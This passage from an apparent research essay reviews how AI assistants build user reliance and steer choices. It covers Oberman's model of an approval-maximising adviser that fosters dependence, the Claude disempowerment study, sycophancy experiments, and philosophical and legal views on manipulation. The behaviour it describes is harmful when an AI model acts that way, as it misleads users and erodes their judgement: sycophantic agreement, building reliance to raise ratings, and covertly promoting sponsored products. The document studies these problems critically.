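Here *δ* is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and *η* is how strongly the message builds it. *η* is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering one. Because of the factor (1 − *ε*), a message adds less when she already follows most of the advice. If her reliance is 0.3, *δ* is 0.02 and *η* is 0.1, her new reliance is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.364. If the adviser sends such a message every round, her reliance levels off at *η* / (*η* + *δ*) = 0.1 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83.

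A message can build reliance without changing what the user does that day. For example, a navigation app could recommend the route a driver was going to take anyway and compliment her on her driving. A test that compared her route with and without that message would show no influence, although she would be more likely to follow the app's next recommendation.

### What a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power as the value she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. The calculation assumes that she chooses her best plan and that the adviser then sends the messages that are worst for her. The adviser's power is how much its messages could change what happens, compared with having no adviser. Like performative power, this measure counts changes for better and for worse, but it covers one person over time instead of averaging over many users.

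Oberman proves that as reliance rises, the adviser's power can't fall and the person's guaranteed value can't rise. The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do on her own, which is realistic for a chatbot because it can write almost any text. An adviser that could only say "turn left" might have less power over an obedient driver than over a less obedient one, because it couldn't send the obedient driver straight on.

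Even low reliance can lead to large losses over time. Suppose a person can get at most 1 per round and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, so a payoff in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as one now. All rounds, including the current one, are then worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 together. The model's upper limit on the guaranteed value she can lose is *ε* / (1 − *γ*)², which is 5 when her reliance *ε* is 0.05. The limit is this high because following bad advice once can make every later round worse.

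### How a helpful adviser earns credit

Suppose a trip on the driver's own best route is worth 0.6 to her. The app can recommend a route worth 0.9 that she couldn't find herself, or a worthless one. If her reliance is 0.5, she can guarantee herself only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30. If the app always recommends the 0.9 route, she gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

| | Reliance 0.5 | Reliance 0.8 |
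|---|---|---|
| Value she can guarantee | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Value she actually gets | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Lost guarantee (0.6 minus the first row) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Credit for actual help (second row minus first) | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Net loss | −0.15 | −0.24 |

Oberman calculates the net loss as the loss from changed circumstances, plus the lost guarantee, minus the credit for actual help. The first term is zero here because each trip starts afresh. A negative net loss means the driver is better off than she would be without the app. Her benefit grows from 0.15 to 0.24, while the value she can guarantee falls from 0.30 to 0.12. Both changes occur because she follows the app more often, so she gains more from good routes and would lose more if the app started recommending bad ones.

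The first term matters when people can't undo what they did. Suppose a person's reliance stays at 0.05 and an adviser recommends, in every round, a step that would leave her permanently worse off. The chance that she has taken it after 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If she has, she remains worse off even after she stops relying on the adviser.

### When building reliance pays

In Oberman's numerical example, a user repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth nothing. Without advice, she always chooses the hard task, but the adviser recommends the easy one. The adviser aims to maximize her total approval, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round.

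A plain answer gets an approval of 1. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and gets 0.9, but it has an *η* of 0.01, so it raises her reliance by 1% of the remaining distance to its maximum. Her reliance also adds to her approval, because someone who has stopped second-guessing the adviser rates the same answer more highly. Reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade.

The first reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains are worth 0.01 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.19, which is more than the initial loss. With a discount factor of *γ*, they are worth 0.01 × *γ* / (1 − *γ*), which equals the loss of 0.1 when *γ* is about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor below this never builds reliance.

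Later messages add less because reliance has less room to grow. Their gain is 0.19 × (1 − *ε*), which falls to 0.1 when reliance reaches 0.47. Reliance reaches that level after 64 messages, and the adviser gives plain answers from then on.

| Reliance-building messages so far | Reliance | Approval in the next round | Value to the user in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
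| 30 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

If the adviser had given only plain answers, both approval and value would have stayed at 1. An operator that looked only at approval would prefer the adviser that builds reliance, even though its user ends up with about half the value.

The incentive disappears if conversations are short and reliance returns to zero after each one. In a 15-round session, the first message yields a gain of 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, just too little to make it worthwhile. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which is enough. Even then, only the first message is worthwhile, so reliance would reach just 0.01 and the user would lose little.

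Oberman finds that checking reliance only at launch doesn't limit it later. The paper also finds that a fixed cap on reliance limits how much guaranteed value a user can lose, and that frequent enough resets remove the incentive to build reliance.

### What the model leaves out

When the person in the model doesn't follow the advice, she acts as if she had never read it. A real driver might see a strange suggested detour, infer that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. Someone who reasons from the advice like this can guarantee herself at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate her loss. Oberman leaves open whether the guaranteed value for someone who reasons this way would always fall as reliance grows.

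In the model, reliance also doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. A real driver would probably check the app's directions more often after it sent her down a dead end. Oberman leaves this out deliberately, to find guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is, but the omission makes the model a poor predictor of how quickly people come to rely on a particular assistant.

The patience threshold is sensitive to forgetting. If reliance faded by 5% per round, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.952, and an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never build reliance. The model also has no rival advisers, so switching costs play no part. It assumes that the person's preferences and unassisted ability stay fixed, so it leaves out the loss to a driver who forgets the roads, which occurs even if the app never misleads her.

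Two of the assumptions concern approval. The first is that people rate the same answer more highly when they rely more on the adviser. Without this, the adviser would gain nothing from building reliance. The second is that users initially rate messages that build reliance lower than plain answers. If they rate them higher instead, even a system that maximises approval only in the current conversation would build reliance as a side effect.

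### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure human power by how many different goals a person could reach. Their formula is

power = log₂ of the sum, over all her possible goals, of (probability of reaching the goal)^*ζ*,

where *ζ* is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With *ζ* = 2, a driver who can reach any of four towns for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she has only a 50% chance of reaching whichever town she chooses, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and her power is log₂ 1 = 0. The probabilities allow for her habits and mistakes, so giving her more options can reduce her power if she has trouble choosing among them.

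An app that reliably took her to any of 16 towns would raise her power from 2 bits to 4 on Heitzig and Potham's measure, but on Oberman's her power would fall as she came to rely on the app. Heitzig and Potham calculate her chances from what the app is expected to do, so their measure reflects what she can achieve while it works as expected. Oberman assumes the worst the app could do, so that measure reflects how well she could manage if it stopped working as expected.

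Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as a goal for AI systems. In a small simulated world, they trained a software robot to increase a person's power without telling it where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. They acknowledge that discouraging dependence would require an extra step, such as having the system assume a small chance that it will later act at random or try to reduce people's power. This step would bring their measure closer to Oberman's.

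### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Both measures require a full description of a person's options, which researchers rarely have for real users, but companies do have records of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill isn't enough to meet this definition. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered, so the driver who follows her app turn by turn isn't necessarily disempowered either, even though she has lost power in Oberman's sense.

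The study looks for three corresponding kinds of distortion. In *reality distortion*, the assistant might confirm a user's self-diagnosis without caveats. *Value judgment distortion* could occur if it tells her that her partner is toxic and she relies on this verdict instead of working out what she values in the relationship. In *action distortion*, it might write a message to her partner that she sends unchanged, even though it doesn't express what she cares about.

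One Claude model first removed conversations where these problems were unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model then rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives these approximate frequencies in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
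| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations with it daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

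In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one, and the table shows how much the frequencies of those levels differ. Errors also matter more when a category is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 6,000 as severe action distortion, those errors would account for the whole reported rate. Sharma and colleagues say the figures are not precise estimates.

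Reality distortion most often happened when Claude agreed with what users already believed, for example that their relatives or the government were plotting against them. Claude rarely made things up. Users mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and seldom objected to them. Most of this isn't steering as defined here, because nothing suggests that Claude or Anthropic favoured the beliefs or decisions in question. It may still be influence, since Claude's agreement could make a user surer of her suspicions.

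### Potential and observed distortion

These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls treatment and largely determines how the patient understands the illness, but this power harms the patient only if the doctor misuses it.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), signs of action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and no signs of value judgment distortion. In some cases, people had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and later said the words didn't feel like their own.

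Sharma and colleagues believe the true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice the distortion or may not return to the same conversation to report it. But even a clear expression of regret doesn't show what the person would have done without Claude. Someone who regrets sending a hostile message might have written a worse one on her own. The study has no baseline for what people would have done without Claude, so it measures neither influence nor benefit.

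The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the personal topics where distortion is most common, so the growing popularity of those topics can't explain all the increase.

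The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have fewer simple failures to complain about as models improve, so conversations about personal problems would make up a larger share of those they rate.

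Because the study examined each conversation separately and didn't follow the same people over time, this trend doesn't show that reliance grows with use. The average could rise even if no individual came to rely on Claude more.

### Why users may rate these conversations highly

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This pattern held for all three kinds of distortion and was consistent across topics.

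When there were signs that distortion had occurred, users rated conversations involving value judgment or action distortion well below average, but still rated those involving reality distortion above average. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. People who had adopted a false belief usually kept believing it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

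Users may give high ratings because they like answers that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may have a strong desire to defer. Deferring isn't always a mistake, and a person who hates writing difficult letters may be right to hand them over. Anthropic describes users in these conversations as voluntarily giving up their judgment rather than being passively manipulated.

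The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations. A user who is glad not to have to make a decision and one who has just been misled may give the same rating. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer to the same request.

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Experiments can make that comparison by giving similar people different answers. Many of these experiments study *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them and avoid correcting them.

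In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than less sycophantic ones. The result was the same whether they read about a hypothetical situation or talked to the AI themselves. Participants also considered the sycophantic model more capable and more honest. In conversations about personal conflicts, the sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated it higher even though it probably made them less likely to reconcile.

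Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

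Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so it may already have been as agreeable as people wanted.

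The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality, and people changed their opinions about equally often with each version. But with only about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, so these results don't show that sycophancy was harmless. The clearest result is that accuracy lowered approval.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that approval ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when responses became sycophantic. People usually found the most flattering replies less warm than moderately supportive ones, except in conversations about relationship conflicts, where warmth rose again at the most extreme level. Approval ratings therefore limit crude flattery, but perhaps least in these conversations, the kind in which Sharma and colleagues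 found the most potential for distortion.

All these studies measured reactions to one or a few conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of those three weeks, users were almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

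This is closer to Oberman's model than the other experiments, because it shows people becoming more willing to consult an assistant as they use it. But people who ask for advice more often don't necessarily follow a larger share of it. Someone could ask about every quarrel and still ignore most of the advice.

The three-week experiment suggests that agreeable answers build reliance, and users often prefer such answers from the start. If so, a system wouldn't need to give up approval today to gain it later, and Oberman's example, which assumes that it would, may be too optimistic.

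### Approval as a training signal

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them. They often collect people's judgments of which answers are better, train a *preference model* to predict them, and train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which such judgments favoured answers that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful. Training on these judgments could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic without anyone intending it.

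Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited such answers, for example by having the user ask for a moral judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They generated 32 answers to each conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preference model then chose the best answer from increasingly large samples of these answers. If it had favoured disempowering answers, their share among the winners would have risen as the samples grew.

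The share of disempowering answers didn't change substantially. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset the bias in users' raw ratings but didn't remove the disempowering answers. The model that classified the answers was inconsistent, and choosing among existing answers is only a rough substitute for training, so the experiment can't show how training an assistant directly on thumbs-up ratings would affect it.

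### What approval measures

A rating records how a user feels about a conversation when she gives it. It can show that the assistant answered her question, didn't waste her time and treated her politely. Feeling understood may be a benefit in itself. When she can check the result immediately, as with a corrected spreadsheet formula, the rating may also be a good guide to whether the assistant helped.

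Approval ratings are a worse guide to advice whose effects appear later. A user who gives a thumbs up to a message for her sister before sending it doesn't yet know how her sister will reply. She also can't compare the answer with the one a neutral assistant would have given, so she may be satisfied with an answer that steered her. If she has become less able to manage without the assistant, her rating may not reflect this, because she may notice it only when the assistant is unavailable or gives bad advice.

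Oberman also claims that reliance itself raises approval, but this remains an assumption. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some people to use an assistant daily for a few weeks and others to go without, then asking both groups to rate the same answers. If a few of those answers contained mistakes, the researchers could also see whether the daily users were less likely to catch them.

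## Whether influence over a better-off user is objectionable

The woman who asked about vacuum cleaners got a better machine than she would have found alone, and the assistant still steered her. Researchers can measure both the gain and the steering, but these measurements don't show whether she has reason to object. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreement affects what researchers should measure.

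### Welfarism and the influencer's ignorance

Welfarists hold that actions are good or bad only because of how they affect people's lives. They therefore don't consider influence wrong in itself, and may approve of manipulation that helps someone. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) explains why welfarists should usually distrust manipulation anyway.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. He rejects definitions that require manipulation to go against the person's interests, because a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that she ends up enjoying.

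Sunstein's main welfarist objection to manipulation is that the manipulator usually doesn't know enough. People tend to know more than anyone else about their own circumstances, tastes and values, an idea he takes from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. A salesman who bypasses a customer's judgement replaces her decision with a less informed one, which can hurt her even if he means well. If he gives her facts instead, she can combine them with what only she knows.

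Sunstein also argues that manipulating someone suggests an aim other than helping them, because a person who only wanted to help could normally explain his reasons. There are exceptions, such as emergencies that leave no time to explain. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets may be another, since they might save lives that plain facts would not.

Neither objection applies to a manipulator who knows everything relevant, never makes mistakes and cares only about the other person's welfare. Sunstein says welfarists should celebrate such a manipulator, after accounting for any distress people feel if they find out they were manipulated. For a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

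An AI assistant may seem closer to this ideal than a salesman because of what it knows, but its knowledge weakens only the argument from ignorance, not the one from motive. The assistant can know far more about vacuum cleaners than the user does, and it may have learned a lot about her from past conversations. This knowledge helps her only if it affects what the assistant promotes. In the e-book experiment, what the assistant promoted did not depend on readers' tastes. A platform can also use its knowledge to find products that will mislead a user, like the glossy products in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

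A welfarist can object to steering even when the user is better off than she would be with no assistant. If the operator could have provided a neutral assistant at the same cost, steering left her worse off than she could have been. But if the operator could not afford to run the assistant without sponsors, the steering assistant may be the best one available to her, in which case a welfarist would have no reason to object.

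### Hidden influence as a wrong in itself

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, acknowledge that online manipulation can harm people economically, but they consider its threat to autonomy the deeper harm. A user who knows that an assistant is trying to sell her something can discount its advice or decide to go along with it. If she doesn't know, someone else has shaped a decision that she thinks is entirely her own, even if she benefits from it.

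Sunstein later discusses this objection alongside the welfarist one in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025). On what he calls Kantian grounds, manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Gabriel and colleagues also treat the two concerns separately, and want relationships with AI assistants both to benefit people and to preserve their autonomy.

If autonomy matters in itself, an operator can wrong a user without changing what she chooses. Suppose an operator's assistant secretly makes four books sound dull to promote a fifth, which the user would have picked from fair descriptions anyway. The measured influence on her choice is zero, but the operator still interfered with how she made it.

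One reply is that nobody can avoid hidden influence. Shops choose their music and lighting to affect customers, friends praise their favourite restaurants, and people rarely know everything that affected a decision. Sunstein thinks it would be "a bit inhuman" to try to remove all manipulation from life.

Defenders of autonomy can answer that people expect some of these influences and can allow for them. For example, people know that advertisements are meant to sell something. Sunstein himself argues that the standard for acceptable influence depends on a person's role, so an advertiser may do things that a friend or a government may not. An assistant presented as an impartial adviser invites a stricter standard than an advertisement does.

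Consent can also make manipulation compatible with autonomy. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Similarly, a user could ask her AI assistant to trick her into going for a run. Clicking "accept" on terms of service that mention sponsored content is much weaker evidence of consent.

Whether disclosure makes such influence acceptable is less clear. Some philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden, but Sunstein offers the counterexample of a cinema that announces that a film contains subliminal advertising and then shows it. In the e-book experiment, more than half the readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. The labels removed much of the secrecy, but they did little if the objection is that the assistant bypassed readers' judgement, because it still described the other books less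 favourably.

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, notes that dignity could be part of welfare instead of a separate value. In that case, manipulation makes the woman with the vacuum cleaner worse off in one respect even if she never finds out, and a full account of her benefit should subtract this loss. The two views would then be closer in theory, but someone would still have to decide how much better a vacuum cleaner must be to make up for that loss.

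### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, who defends the view that freedom is non-domination, argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. The slave may do as he likes all his life, but only because his master lets him. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework of reasons why influence may be unethical, cites an account that calls this "reserve control".

Pettit's objection applies even to a provider that treats its users perfectly. Suppose a provider could take 40 from a locked-in user, but there is only a 1% chance that it ever will. A welfarist would count an expected loss of 0.01 × 40 = 0.40. Pettit would object that the user keeps the 40 only because of the provider's goodwill. A more generous chief executive might reduce the chance to 0.1%, but the user would depend on that goodwill just as much.

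Critics can reply that everyone depends on experts they can't hold to account. A patient can't judge her surgeon's decisions, and a passenger can't check what the pilot is doing. If this kind of dependence made people unfree, they could be free only by doing without experts.

A defender of non-domination can answer that surgeons don't have unchecked power. Courts and licensing boards can punish a surgeon who puts his own interests first, and they protect the patient even if she knows nothing about surgery. The objection to AI providers' influence therefore depends on whether similar checks apply to them, not only on how much people rely on their assistants. Competition is one such check if users can leave easily. But users and regulators can't respond to steering they don't notice, and most of the e-book readers didn't notice any.

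Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, raises related objections to power exercised through AI systems, which can affect people's interests directly, change their options, or shape their beliefs and desires. Lazar argues that good results don't fully answer these objections. Such power can limit individual freedom, and it puts even well-treated people in an unequal relation with those who control the system. It can also prevent a society from deciding together how to run important parts of its life.

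Lazar therefore asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps could have helped health authorities trace infected people's contacts, but this would have reduced privacy. Apple and Google chose a system that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that public health authorities should have made this decision, even if the companies struck the right balance.

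Lazar allows that the good done with power may outweigh these objections. Their weight also depends on how strongly the power affects each person, how much of their life it covers, and how many people it reaches. An assistant that changes one purchase has little power over the buyer. But an assistant that shifted every voter's opinion by a fraction of a percentage point could decide a close election. An experiment that reports only the average effect per person could make this power look trivial.

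### Putting outside interests first

SHAPE stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Influence is exogenous when it advances interests the person doesn't hold. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say such influence may be wrong if it puts those interests ahead of the person's own, even if the person isn't harmed and the influencer gains nothing.

In the shop example, product A and the sponsored product S may both be worth 85 to the user, so steering her to S leaves her no worse off. But the assistant would also have pushed S if S had been worth 60, so she avoided a loss only by luck. A doctor who always prescribes a sponsor's drug gives his patients the same reason to complain, even if the drug is currently as good as any other.

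The objection applies when the user's interests conflict with an outside interest and the adviser favours the outside interest. It doesn't condemn ordinary business, since a baker can make money by selling bread that people want, without putting his interests ahead of theirs.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete or that its categories are fully separate, and they don't say how much weight to give each reason. A reader can therefore use the framework to identify a possible objection to a free assistant that favours its sponsors, but not to decide whether the assistant is worth having despite it.

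### A companion that its provider can rewrite

Providers can change an assistant's whole manner as well as what it recommends. In February 2023, the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika. People who had talked to their companions for months or years then described them as cold, distant or "a different person".

Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that such cases involve a wrong that doesn't depend on harm. Companion apps encourage users to expect what they would expect from a friend, such as commitment and a willingness to answer for hurtful behaviour. These expectations make sense between friends because each is responsible for her own behaviour, and no outsider can rewrite her personality or replace her while the friendship continues.

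A provider can do all of this to a companion. If the companion suddenly turns cold, the user can complain to it, but the company made the decision and isn't part of the conversation. Lange concludes that it is wrong to encourage the expectations of a friendship while keeping a power that makes them impossible to guarantee. By "wrong" he means that there is a serious reason against doing so, which other reasons may outweigh. This reason applies even if the provider means well and never releases a harmful update.

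The argument differs from Pettit's because it depends on what the app encourages people to expect. A provider could have the same power over a customer service chatbot without committing this wrong, since it doesn't encourage users to treat the chatbot as a friend. The problem also doesn't arise if a user runs a companion on her own computer and controls how it behaves.

One might expect users to know all this, because the terms of service describe the companion as a product. Lange replies that designers build these apps so that this knowledge doesn't govern how people respond to them. He compares the provider to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and can't then cancel the resulting obligations by pointing to a disclaimer.

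One of Lange's own cases shows why removing the power completely could be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate harmful ideas. The company used the same power to reverse the update within days. A provider that needed each user's agreement to change its model would find it harder to correct such mistakes.

Lange's proposals therefore limit the power without abolishing it. A provider shouldn't let a companion promise to "always be here" unless it is willing to honor that promise. He also suggests advance notice of changes to a companion's personality, independent review of updates, and a way for users to take their history elsewhere. In his view, these measures would only partly replace the accountability that friends have to each other.

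### When the system changes what the user wants

Researchers often judge whether a user is better off by asking whether she got what she wanted. This test is hard to apply if the system has changed what she wants. Suppose a man goes hiking every Saturday, but his AI assistant keeps suggesting an online game. After a year, he plays all day and has lost interest in hiking. Without the assistant, he would still hike and enjoy it as much as before.

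| | Value by his earlier preferences | Value by his later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 8 | 2 |
| Gaming | 3 | 9 |
| Benefit of the assistant | 3 − 8 = −5 | 9 − 2 = +7 |

The assistant made him worse off judged by his earlier preferences and better off judged by his later ones. A researcher could also compare how much he enjoys gaming now with how much he would have enjoyed hiking if his tastes had stayed the same, which gives a benefit of 9 − 8 = +1. More data on his behaviour wouldn't show which comparison is right.

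Always using the earlier preferences would be a mistake. If the assistant had introduced him to choral singing instead, with the same numbers, the change would still be a loss of 5 by his earlier preferences, yet many people are glad that somebody taught them to love music. Always using the later preferences would also be a mistake, because a system could then justify any change by making people like the result.

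Carroll and colleagues found that their simulated recommenders also scored differently when judged by users' earlier and later preferences, and they have since formalised this choice. A standard model of an AI system scores action *a* in situation *s* with a fixed function *R*(*s*, *a*). Their model instead uses *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*), where *θ* stands for the person's preferences, which the system's actions can change. The designer must then choose which *θ* to use when adding up the scores.

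The designer could use the person's initial preferences, her final ones, those she has at each moment, or those she would have developed without the system. A more cautious rule allows the system to influence her only if, by every set of preferences under consideration, the result is at least as good as leaving her alone. In the example, this rule forbids the assistant from promoting the game, because the man's earlier preferences give a benefit of −5. It also forbids introducing him to singing.

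Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked causing unwanted influence or was too cautious. Designers who use their model must state which preferences count, but the model doesn't determine which they should choose.

Someone who cares about autonomy could instead ask how the man's tastes changed. If the assistant openly suggested the game and he grew to like it, he has less to complain about than if it timed its suggestions for evenings when he was lonely. The answer could distinguish the two cases even though their numbers in the table are the same.

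### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it causes significant harm or is likely to. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The draft bans such a technique if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm to her or someone else. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps these conditions but requires the harm to be at least "reasonably likely". The ban has applied since February 2025.

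Most influence that leaves users better off therefore falls outside the ban, even if it is hidden and deliberate. One exception is influence that helps the user but seriously harms somebody else, such as manipulating her into a profitable scheme that ruins her relatives. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but it must be significant.

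The ban's wording also doesn't specify a baseline for harm. In the original shop example, a user steered from A to S loses 25 compared with choosing A, but gains 10 compared with the average for people who shop alone. If the product were a vacuum cleaner, even the loss relative to A would rarely be significant harm.

EU consumer law comes closer to protecting autonomy. Under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can break the law by misleading consumers in a way likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy. Nobody has to prove that consumers ended up worse off. The directive also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. A company whose shopping assistant secretly promoted sponsored books could therefore break the law even if users enjoyed the books.

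In 2025, the Commission also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address problems such as deceptive design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Such a law would protect better-off users less if it made harm a condition, as the AI Act does.

Sunstein urges lawmakers to be cautious because manipulation is so common and takes so many forms that a general ban would probably do more harm than good. He thinks the case for legal limits is strongest when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing a person's judgement. An assistant that secretly persuades people to buy its sponsors' products could meet both conditions.

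### What each objection would have researchers measure

| Reason for objecting | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The influence lowers well-being | How people's choices turn out, compared with those of people who used a neutral assistant |
| It is hidden or gets round people's judgement | Which techniques the assistant uses, whether people notice them, and whether they would accept them if they knew |
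| The provider has unchecked power | What the provider could do, what users would lose by leaving, and who could stop it |
| Outside interests come first | What the assistant recommends when the sponsor's interests conflict with the user's |
| A companion invites expectations that its provider can't guarantee | What users come to expect, and which changes the provider can make without their agreement |
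| The system changes what people want | How they value the outcome by their earlier and later preferences, and how the change came about |

Researchers could test for outside interests without human participants. They could keep the payment for S the same and vary S's value to the user from 40 to 95, while A's value stays at 85. An assistant that puts the user first should recommend S only when it is worth at least 85. Running the same test without a sponsor would show how many of the wrong recommendations are ordinary mistakes.

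It is harder to find out whether people would accept an influence if they knew about it. Someone may forgive an assistant for influencing her because she loves her new vacuum cleaner. Researchers could reduce this problem by explaining the technique before people know how their choices turned out. The wording of the explanation would still matter, because people might accept an assistant that "highlights partner products" but object to one that "makes other products sound worse", even if both phrases describe the same behaviour.

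Researchers would need to examine a provider's contracts, the laws that apply to it and how hard it is for users to switch to a rival to assess whether its power is unchecked. They could also check whether an outsider would notice if the provider started to steer its users.
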